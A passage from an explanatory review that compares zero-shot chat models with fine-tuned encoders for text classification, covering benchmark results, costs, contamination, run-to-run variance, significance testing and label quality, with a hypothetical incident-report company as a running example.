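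Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found the same contrast within a single study. Their encoders beat most of the chat models at sorting web pages into 8 genres, news articles into 17 topics and parliamentary speeches into 22 topics, but GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked better on average. Their average ranks across the 14 test sets, on a scale of 1 (best) to 10, were 2.29 and 2.36, compared with 3.21 for the encoders.

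Language mattered less than one might expect. Most of the chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on sentiment in the South Slavic languages than in English, and 3 to 10 points lower on parliamentary topics. Llama 3.3, which does not officially support any South Slavic language, lost no more than the others. Piccolo and colleagues found that translating their Italian instructions into the language of each text changed the best zero-shot systems' results by less than one point.

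In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the encoders had their largest leads on Chinese hate speech, some of it disguised with emoji or sound-alike words. On the undisguised version, the best encoder had an F1 of 89.4%, against 65.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 79.6% for GPT-4o, whose score came from an earlier study. Encoders were also better at recognising legal text in source code (96.0% against 81.7% for Llama 3 8B) and malicious code (99.7% against 96.3%).

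Llama beat the best encoder, however, at telling true statements from false ones, scoring 86.2% to the encoder's 75.8%. This task requires facts about the world, and an encoder can't learn the facts it needs for new statements from a few thousand training examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that encoders suit tasks with recognisable patterns in the text, while chat models suit tasks that need knowledge or deep understanding. That broad division seems right, but the chat models were small and are now out of date. GPT-4o's lead of almost 14 points over Qwen on hate speech suggests that a stronger model would have considerably narrowed the encoders' lead on other tasks.

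Encoders also do better on labels from specialised fields. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) is about sorting citations in scientific papers by their purpose. On one dataset, the best prompt reached a macro-F1 of 61.7%, while five training runs of SPECTER, an encoder for scientific text, scored between 63.9% and 75.7%.

The table lists the main results. Scores are macro-F1 in percent, except those from Zhang and colleagues, which are F1. An asterisk marks chat models that newer ones had replaced by late 2026.

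| Source | Task (number of labels) | Training texts | Best zero-shot chat model | Best encoder | Decoding and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valdes Gonzalez | IMDB film reviews (2) | 25,000 | Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 96.5 | RoBERTa, 94.8 | Temperature 0, one label |
| Valdes Gonzalez | SST-2 phrases (2) | 47,144 | Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 91.8 | BERT, 94.4 | Temperature 0, one label |
| Valdes Gonzalez | AG News topics (4) | 120,000 | Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 91.4 | RoBERTa, 94.6 | Temperature 0, one label |
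| Valdes Gonzalez | DBPedia categories (14) | 560,000 | Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 98.8 | BERT, 99.4 | Temperature 0, one label |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese hate speech (2) | 70% of the dataset | GPT-4o*, 79.6 | ERNIE, 89.4 | Direct answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | True or false statements (2) | 70% of the dataset | Llama 3 8B*, 86.2 | ELECTRA, 75.8 | Direct answer |
| Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues | Parliamentary sentiment (3) | 13,000 | Most models* level or ahead | XLM-RoBERTa | Temperature 0, label as a digit |
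| Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues | Genres and topics (8 to 22) | About 30,000 for parliamentary topics | Most models* behind | XLM-RoBERTa | Temperature 0, label as a digit |
| Baral and colleagues | Nepali sentiment (3) | 2,235 | Claude Opus 5.5, 89.6 | NepBERTa, 87.7 | Coding agent, 40 to 60 sentences at a time |
| Piccolo and colleagues | Emotion, ten datasets (4) | 1,305 to 24,802 | GPT-6 Luna, 70.6 | XLM-RoBERTa, 71.7 | Default temperature, no reasoning, one label |

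### What a label's name leaves out

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, looked for what classifiers learn from training that a prompt doesn't contain. They replaced the classifier in each of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial decision model. A decision model takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev isn't a chat model, but it also works from a description of the task alone. Piccolo and colleagues found it as accurate as GPT-6 Luna at classifying emotions.

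Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 where the published method had not learned from the task's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases, so Jev would probably do better on a random sample of papers.

They then looked for the main cause on each of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, and traced 18 of the shortfalls to a convention that the label's name doesn't state. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, the annotators used "incitement to violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. The incident company's rule that a sore wrist counts as harm is a similar convention.

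Stating the annotators' conventions in the prompt raised Jev's scores by only 2.5 points on average, whereas a full search for better questions, guided by labelled data, added 14.4. Some of what annotators do is probably hard to put into a rule.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that a model can hold relevant information and still give the wrong label. They trained a small classifier on the vectors that Qwen computes internally while reading a text. On the plain hate-speech data, this classifier had an F1 of 82.1%, compared with 65.9% when they asked Qwen for the label. The labelled examples seem to have helped mainly by showing where to divide the categories, rather than by adding new understanding of the texts.

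Encoders lose much of their advantage on texts from another source. When Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder on one emotion dataset and tested it on another, its average fell from 71.7% to 55.3%, about 15 points below Luna. The four emotions were the same throughout, so much of what the encoder had learned was specific to one dataset's texts and annotators. The incident company would probably see a similar loss if it bought an encoder trained on another firm's reports.

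Jev also did worse relative to published methods when tasks had more labels. It reached a median of 87% of the published score on tasks with at most ten labels, and 61% on tasks with a hundred or more. It replaced the published method on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. But having many labels is not a problem if their names are clear. On a task with 53 scientific fields, Jev's accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 70.2% for a method trained on a few examples per field.

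### How many labelled examples does an encoder need?

There is no single number at which encoders overtake prompting. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* cites a 2025 study by Pecher and colleagues in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, but could need thousands to beat them on tasks with two labels. It also cites Zschache and Hartwig (2026), who used 189 examples to train a logistic regression on sentence embeddings (vectors that represent whole sentences). This simple classifier was more accurate than every zero-shot model they tested. Other studies give further points of comparison:

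| Labelled training examples | Task | Trained classifier against the zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Average over Pecher and colleagues' tasks | Level |
| 189 | Zschache and Hartwig's task | Ahead |
| 224 | Nepali sentiment, three classes | 83.3% against 89.6% |
| 500 | Eight tasks with large gaps, chosen by Šuppa and Kopčan | Ahead of Jev on seven |
| 2,235 | Nepali sentiment, three classes | 87.7% against 89.6%, possibly chance |
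| 25,000 | IMDB film reviews | 94.8% against 96.5% |

The number of labeled examples a fine-tuned encoder needs to match a zero-shot model depends mainly on how accurate the zero-shot model is. On IMDB, the zero-shot model already recognizes positive reviews well, and an encoder fine-tuned on 25,000 examples did not match it. On a task with unusual conventions, the zero-shot model is much less accurate, and a few hundred examples can be enough.

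These counts leave out the labelled texts used to choose among training settings. The encoders trained on 500 examples used another 376 to 1,000 texts for this, for a total of 876 to 1,500. Encoders can also perform badly when trained on few examples. IndicBERTv2 scored 48.1% when trained on 224 Nepali sentences, but 83.8% with a quarter of the training data. On a task about the order of events in news stories, encoders trained on 500 examples scored 30.8%, while Jev scored 54.4% with no examples.

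A team with 500 labelled texts can train an encoder, but two other options did better when Šuppa and Kopčan compared them on 13 tasks. They measured how much of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the published method each option closed. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59%. Using the labels to rewrite Jev's questions and adjust its probabilities closed 72%, without training the model itself. The best option was to fine-tune Qwen3.8 27B, a much larger open model, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. This closed 97% of the gap, but took about an hour on a data-centre GPU for each task. Model size seems to matter, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Huynh and Pham fine-tuned with LoRA scored 0.812, slightly below BERT.

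A chat model can also provide the training labels, as GPT-4.1 did for Törnberg and Chueri's encoder. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues recommend this method for large collections of text. Their news-topic encoder, which achieved a good result, comes from a project that used no manually labelled training data.

### Classifiers that need no labels for the task

Other kinds of models can also classify text without labelled examples. In the BTZSC benchmark, Aarab compared 38 models from several families, none of which received labelled examples for the tasks. This differs from the comparisons above because the encoders, like the chat models, could not learn a dataset's conventions.

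Entailment encoders work like Yin and colleagues' 2019 system, by testing whether the text implies a sentence about each label. Embedding models turn the text and each label description into separate vectors, u and v, and choose the label whose vector points in the most similar direction:

```
similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
```

Rerankers come from search engines, where they score how well a document answers a query. Aarab used the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. For the chat models, which had at most 12 billion parameters, he used next-token probabilities. The table shows the macro-F1 of the model with the highest overall average in each family.

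| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B (reranker) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B (chat model) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| GTE-large (embedding model) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (entailment encoder) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The chat model won only on topics, and six of the eleven datasets in that group are really about toxic or offensive language. The entailment encoder, which has about 300 million parameters, beat it on sentiment. The winning reranker is a generative language model, and Qwen3 8B, a chat model of the same size, scored 0.66. The reranker's lead therefore suggests that training a model to match texts with descriptions is useful, but it doesn't show that encoders are better.

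Chat models improved with size, from 0.28 at 270 million parameters to 0.65 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Embedding models hardly improved beyond a few hundred million parameters. Aarab did not test any large hosted model, so the benchmark doesn't show whether GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5 would beat the reranker.

Embedding models offered the best balance of speed and accuracy. They can compute the label vectors once and then need only one pass per text, however many labels there are. An entailment encoder or a reranker needs a separate pass for each label, so each request on the banking dataset, which has 77 labels, takes 77 passes.

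*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to misinformation, found that fine-tuned models did better than zero-shot ones. The older entailment encoder BART-MNLI was a strong zero-shot baseline and took 0.05 seconds per text, while Llama 3 70B took up to 42 seconds.

Decision models belong in this group too. OpenAI's decision service runs on GPT-6 Luna, and Piccolo and colleagues found that the accuracy of the two was within one point. A small open decision model, Strands Decider 2B, beat a chat model of the same size, Qwen3.5 2B, by almost ten points. To test whether the format explained this gap, Piccolo and colleagues also read label probabilities directly from the Qwen model, which changed its score by only 0.1 points. The gain therefore came from the decision model's training, which partly used the outputs of a larger model.

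### Cost and speed

Valdes Gonzalez calculated running costs from list prices in January 2026. The encoders ran on a rented server with two processor cores and two gigabytes of memory, at $24 per million core-seconds and $2.50 per million gigabyte-seconds. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For a million AG News articles, this gives:

```
BERT:    0.197 seconds × (2 × $24 + 2 × $2.50)  =  $10.44
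GPT-4o:  106.4 tokens × $2.50 + 1 token × $10   =  $276.00
```

Across the four benchmarks, classifying a million texts cost between $5 and $33 with an encoder and between $192 and $1,175 with a zero-shot chat model. The encoder figures assume a server that is always busy and exclude the cost of labelling and training.

Suppose the incident company pays someone $30 an hour to label 2,000 training reports at 30 seconds each, which costs $500. At the AG News prices, the encoder saves $266 per million texts, so it recovers that cost after about 1.9 million texts. A company with 100 reports a day would spend only about $10 a year on GPT-4o, so recovering the $500 would take about 50 years.

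Newer small models push this break-even point much higher. Piccolo and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6 Luna at about $20 per million requests, although they couldn't confirm two of the three API prices in their comparison. If the encoder saved only $10 per million texts, it would need to classify 50 million to pay for itself. By contrast, classifying a million reports with a large reasoning model would cost $8,000 in the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 example, which used 300 output tokens per report.

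Encoders are usually faster than chat models, but not always. On SST-2, the median response time was 98 to 147 milliseconds for the encoders, 377 for GPT-4o and 1,394 for Claude. On the much longer IMDB reviews, BERT took 480 milliseconds and RoBERTa 622, while GPT-4o took 345. The encoders ran without a GPU, which makes long texts slow to process. Valdes Gonzalez writes in the summary that the encoders had one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency, which is true of the cost on most of the benchmarks but not of the latency.

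Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per speech for the encoder, between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds for most chat models and 5.5 seconds for GPT-5. They describe the chat models as three to seven times slower, but by their own figures most are 30 to 70 times slower. Processing a million speeches one at a time would take the encoder about six hours and most chat models one to two weeks. Sending many requests at once to a hosted model shortens this time, up to the provider's limit.

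A decision model removes much of the delay. In Piccolo and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Luna took a median of 1.1 seconds to write a label, while OpenAI's decision service took 0.23 seconds. When they repeated the test with one request at a time, Luna still took about five times as long.

A company can also use an encoder for most texts and send only the uncertain ones to a chat model. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* reports that such a combination came within about 2% of the chat model's accuracy at half its latency. The incident company would still need labelled reports to train the encoder, and it would have to choose how uncertain a classification must be for the report to go to the chat model.

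## Which evaluation choices can reverse the comparison?

Many of the gaps between chat models and encoders are only one or two points. A researcher can reverse a gap that small without changing either model, for example by picking a prompt after seeing the test scores or by reporting a different metric.

### What each classifier knows about the task

A fine-tuned encoder learns the annotators' habits from their labels, while a zero-shot chat model is given only the label names or, at best, the codebook (the written rules the annotators followed). *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts even training on another split of the same benchmark as contamination (the leaking of test material into training data). By that definition, fine-tuning an encoder on a benchmark's own training split is deliberate contamination.

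A codebook only partly makes up for this. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine chat models on datasets that each define toxic language differently. For example, "you are awful at this" may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech (*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, 2026, their summary for general readers). They asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how close the explanation came to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (correlation 0.41, after allowing for differences between datasets).

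Adding the correct definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of their zero-shot errors. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the gold labels, in which case a better prompt shouldn't change the model's answer. Using a definition from another dataset could affect accuracy much more. On comments from Fox News, average accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a definition written for gaming to 78.4% with one written for hate speech on Twitter.

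Whether unequal information is unfair depends on the question. If the incident company wants to know whether labelling 500 reports is worth the money, it should compare an encoder trained on them with a chat model that has seen none. If it already has the 500 labels, it should use them both to train the encoder and to improve the chat model's prompt.

### Choosing prompts and checkpoints

Valdes Gonzalez trained each encoder for up to four passes over the data, saved a version after each pass and used validation data to choose among them. The validation set for the film reviews had 12,500 texts. The chat models got one fixed prompt template, so only the encoders could adapt to the benchmark.

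The opposite bias arises when a researcher tries several prompts on the test split and publishes only the best score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and any two of them differ in correctness on 6% of the reports. The highest of the ten scores will exceed their average by about 0.8 points on 1,000 reports, and by about 2.7 points on 100, purely by chance. An encoder's test score isn't inflated in this way if its settings were chosen on a separate validation split.

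Trying many models has the same effect. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared nine chat models with one encoder per task, found that some of the nine did at least as well as the encoder, and concluded that prompting can match fine-tuning. But nine chat models have more chances to win by luck than one encoder does. The study's average ranks are better evidence, because each one combines a single model's results on all 14 test sets.

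The chat model and the fine-tuned encoder should get the same development data and a similar number of attempts, and the researcher should use the test split only once. More tuning won't necessarily help the chat model. When Casanova and colleagues used a program to select examples for the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.3%.

### Test texts the chat model may have seen

Public benchmarks have been on the web for years, so a chat model's training data may include the test texts and perhaps their gold labels. That would raise its score without making it better at classifying new texts. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that even masked or altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as clean examples of the same task.

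Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, directly measured how much seeing test facts in training raises accuracy. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact that alone determined which was right, then trained two versions of each model on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose facts the model had seen, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The training data repeated each fact many times, so the figures don't apply to film reviews, but they are well above the gaps between models in many comparisons.

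Detecting contamination from outside is difficult. In a common test, the researcher gives the model the first part of a text and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran this test on seven open models with maths problems and found errors in both directions. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5 7B was flagged on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. Short endings are often easy to guess. With 80% of the text given, the test flagged 6.2% of attempts on problems published after all seven models were released, even when it required an exact match. The test also found almost no recall in models fine-tuned from others that it flags heavily, so a clean result is weak evidence against contamination.

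Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of a text and leaving at least 15 words to complete. A text then needs at least 25 words if the prompt includes 40% of it, and about 38 if the prompt includes 60%. This rules out many tweets and most of the phrases in SST-2. Completing a text also doesn't show that the model has memorized the text's label.

Other tests measure how predictable a text is to the model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, using a model whose developers had deliberately added test items to its training data. For items added once, the tests ranked a contaminated item above a clean one 52% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For items added 64 or 256 times, they did so at least 96% of the time. They propose that developers plant some test items in the training data and use them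 to correct inflated scores. Ten planted items can be enough to calibrate the simplest tests, but a customer of a hosted model can't plant any.

There is little evidence on text classification itself. Casanova and colleagues found that models that reproduced more of a toxicity dataset's text were no more accurate on that dataset. This is mildly reassuring, but their measures have the same weaknesses as the completion test.

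Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept most of their test sets private to prevent contamination. Only the parliamentary sentiment data is public, and sentiment is also the task on which most chat models matched or beat the encoder. Contamination could explain part of that result, but so could the task itself, because sentiment needs fewer special rules than topics or genres, and chat models have done well on other sentiment data too. Separating the two explanations would require a test on new sentiment data, labelled after the models were trained. The incident company avoids this problem if its reports have never been public.

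### Training seeds, prompts and repeated runs

Training the same encoder twice with different seeds gives two different classifiers, because the seed sets the starting values of the classification layer and the order of the examples. A different sample of training texts would also change the result. A chat model's score varies with the prompt, the load on the server and, if the temperature is above zero, sampling.

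Valdes Gonzalez trained every encoder with three seeds and ran every chat model three times at temperature zero. On the film reviews, the standard deviation was 0.12 points for RoBERTa and 0.01 for Claude. On news topics, GPT-4o varied more than any encoder, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa. These figures leave out some of the main sources of variation, because the encoders' training texts and the chat models' prompt did not change between runs.

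Other studies average several encoder seeds and compare the result with a single run of a chat model. If s_E and s_C are the standard deviations between encoder runs and between chat-model prompts, and the researcher uses m encoders and k prompts, the variance of the measured gap from these sources is

```
s_E² / m + s_C² / k
```

If scores have a standard deviation of one point across encoders and one point across prompts, the gap between the mean of five encoders and a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1.10 points. Using five of each reduces it to 0.63. A single prompt also gives no estimate of the variation across prompts, so only the encoder gets an error bar. If the researcher chose that prompt because it scored well, the comparison is also biased toward the chat model.

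A better design repeats both. The company could draw five training samples of 500 reports, train one encoder on each with a new seed, and write five prompts before looking at any test results. All ten classifiers label the same 1,000 test reports. These accuracies are invented:

| | Five runs, lowest to highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (new sample and seed each time) | 85.1, 86.0, 86.4, 87.0, 87.5 | 86.4 |
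| Chat model (new prompt each time) | 83.2, 84.6, 85.2, 85.9, 86.6 | 85.1 |

The encoder wins in 20 of the 25 possible pairings, so a study with one run of each model would have had a one-in-five chance of finding the chat model ahead. Running each prompt twice would show how much of the spread comes from sampling or the server.

Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard confidence intervals ignore the effect of such choices, and that the problem gets worse with more data. Adding test items narrows the interval around one prompt's score but doesn't bring that score closer to another prompt's.

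This variation matters for a claim about methods, such as "fine-tuning beats prompting". But a company that has already trained an encoder and fixed a prompt can test those two classifiers on its own reports.

### Testing a gap of 1.5 points

Suppose an encoder and a chat model label the same 1,000 incident reports. Both are right on 820, only the encoder is right on 60, only the chat model is right on 45, and neither is right on 75. The encoder's accuracy is 88.0% and the chat model's is 86.5%, a gap of 1.5 points.

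McNemar's test, like the earlier comparison of two prompts, uses only the reports on which one classifier was right and the other wrong, here 105. The test statistic is

```
(60 - 45)² / (60 + 45) = 225 / 105 = 2.14
```

The encoder's 60 wins against the chat model's 45 give a p-value of about 0.14, so equally accurate classifiers would show a gap at least this large in about one test in seven. The 95% interval for the gap is about −0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With the same proportions, the company would need roughly 1,800 reports for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If 20 of the encoder's wins came from invalid outputs by the chat model and the researcher dropped those reports, the chat model would lead by 45 to 40.

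Macro-F1 can point the other way. The table splits the same 1,000 reports by gold label:

| Gold label | Reports | Only the encoder right | Only the chat model right | F1, encoder | F1, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | 100 | 3 | 28 | 0.640 | 0.727 |
| no harm | 700 | 47 | 12 | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| no evidence | 200 | 10 | 5 | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| All (macro-F1) | 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 0.796 | 0.805 |

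The chat model now leads by 0.9 points. McNemar's test doesn't apply to macro-F1, so the researcher uses a bootstrap. The researcher draws 1,000 reports at random from the test split with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each report keeps its gold label and both predictions. The researcher computes the difference in macro-F1 on this set, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. For these counts, the interval runs from about 2.5 points in the encoder's favour to 4.3 in the chat model's.

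So neither overall score settles the comparison, but the models clearly differ in the first row of the table. The chat model found 80 of the 100 injuries and the encoder only 55. The chat model alone found 28 and the encoder alone found 3, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. The chat model also raised more false alarms, labelling 40 reports without an injury as "harm" against the encoder's 17.

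The choice of test reports can also reverse the result. If the company saved money by testing on a subset with equal numbers of each label, the chat model's expected accuracy would be 82.5% and the encoder's 76.7%. Injuries would make up a third of the test instead of a tenth, which would turn the encoder's 1.5-point lead into a deficit of almost six points.

Small subsets also add noise. Three of the genre test sets used by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues have 80 texts each, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. In the tweets that Pipal and colleagues used, one topic label has only six examples, so changing one prediction moves that label's recall by 17 points and macro-F1 by several points.

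### Labels without scores

An encoder returns a probability for every label, so the company can choose how cautiously to classify reports. It might file a report under "harm" whenever that label's probability is above 0.2, even if "no harm" scores higher. Lowering this threshold finds more injuries but causes more false alarms. A precision-recall curve shows this trade-off at every threshold.

A chat model that returns a bare label gives one precision-recall point instead of a curve. In the example, its precision for "harm" is 0.67 at a recall of 0.80, while the encoder's is 0.76 at a recall of 0.55. These points don't show which classifier is better at recognising injuries. To find out, the company can lower the encoder's threshold until its recall is also 0.80 and then compare precision. If the encoder's precision is 0.70 at that recall, it is the better choice, even though its recall was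 much lower at the original threshold.

Calibration can't be measured from a bare label either, because the label comes without a probability. Token probabilities solve this when the host returns them. Repeated sampling is a coarser substitute, since ten samples of a report allow only eleven possible scores.

Asking the model to state its confidence works less well. Casanova and colleagues had their models give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the prompt contained the right definition or one from another dataset. With the least suitable definition, average confidence was 88.5% and accuracy was 76.4%. Encoders can be overconfident too, but an engineer can measure and correct their overconfidence using their probabilities and some validation data.

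### When the gold labels are in doubt

Random mistakes in the gold labels lower every classifier's score. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will score about 95%. Consistent mistakes are worse for a comparison because an encoder can learn them. Suppose the annotators ignored the company's rule on slight injuries and labeled 50 of the 1,000 reports "no harm" instead of "harm". An encoder trained on the same annotators' labels copies the mistake and is marked right on all 50, while a chat model that follows the written rule is marked wrong on all 50. Correcting the labels would lower the encoder's score by five points and raise the chat model's by five.

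Many texts have no clearly correct label. Two trained coders initially disagreed on 6% to 21% of the tweets used by Pipal and colleagues, depending on the question. Some studies drop such texts, which removes the cases where the classifiers are most likely to differ. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues think that removing hard examples from their South Slavic genre data helps explain why the encoder did so well on it.

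Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether chat models disagree with people more than people disagree with one another. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political-science studies, made up of 13 articles from leading journals and a harder case on climate security. Thirteen language models and the three authors labelled 100 texts per study, using the same codebook. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

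On the seven studies where people agreed more, alpha was 0.61 among people and between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B. On the other seven, alpha was 0.28 among people and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models. In the first group, the models also matched one person's label more often when the other two people agreed with each other (about 89% of texts) than when they didn't (66%).

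A clearer codebook for one of the studies raised alpha among people from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 or more, though two small models got worse with the longer instructions. The improvement is good evidence that vague rules cause much of the disagreement. The evidence that models label as well as people is weaker, because the three coders had no training and never discussed difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more.

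### Conclusions drawn from the labels

Researchers often use labels to estimate quantities such as the share of reports that involve injuries. Of the 1,000 incident reports, 10% are truly "harm". The encoder assigns that label to 7.2% of the reports and the chat model to 12%, so the encoder undercounts injuries and the chat model overcounts them. Chat models can also differ from each other in this way. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, an audit of three 7-billion-parameter models on tweets, found that the models did not all err in the same direction. One, Zephyr, systematically avoided harmful labels.

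Errors distort a comparison between groups more when error rates differ between them. Suppose 10% of reports from a warehouse and 10% from an office describe injuries, and the chat model finds 80% of them at each site. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other warehouse reports "harm" because they mention crashes, but only 1% of the other office reports. The measured injury rates are then 12.5% for the warehouse and 8.9% for the office. With 2,000 reports from each site, this difference is highly statistically significant, although the true rates are equal.

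Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often replacing human labels with model labels changes a study's conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social-science research, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. With the smallest models the figure was 50%, hardly better than the 53% with random labels.

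GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed another 4%. High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion, but on one task, a model with an F1 score of 96% still led to one 16% of the time.

Researchers can easily get the answer they prefer by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the hypotheses where the human labels did show one, at least one combination reversed its direction. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

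Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections that combine the two kinds of label also reduced false positives, but could raise the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

Both studies advise researchers to try several models and check the labels against human coding, and both found that prompting style matters less than other factors. They disagree about whether a mismatch with the human labels is necessarily a model error. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence, since another careful person might have chosen differently.

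Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well annotators agree on a task and how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion, while Nakamura and colleagues later found that models agree less with people where people agree less with each other. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier Baumann study had already removed the disputed texts and counted changed conclusions rather than changed labels. It also tested older models, with GPT-4o among the strongest, while the Nakamura study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

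A model can therefore agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still change a study's conclusions, because a second team of people might change them too. Measuring how much of the 31% is specific to models would require a second team to relabel the same texts and repeat the same hypothesis tests. Until then, the figure is best read as the risk that a conclusion changes when a model's labels replace one set of human labels, which isn't quite the same as the risk that the conclusion is wrong.

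Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range that covers every defensible labelling of the ambiguous texts. The incident company can do this for its comparison of the encoder and the chat model. Suppose a safety officer reviews the 105 reports that only one classifier got right and decides that both labels are defensible for 30 of them, of which 20 had counted for the encoder and 10 for the chat model. Of the other 75, the encoder got 40 right and the chat model 35. The encoder's result then ranges from 3.5 points ahead, if all 30 ambiguous reports count for it, to 2.5 points behind, if they all count for the chat model.
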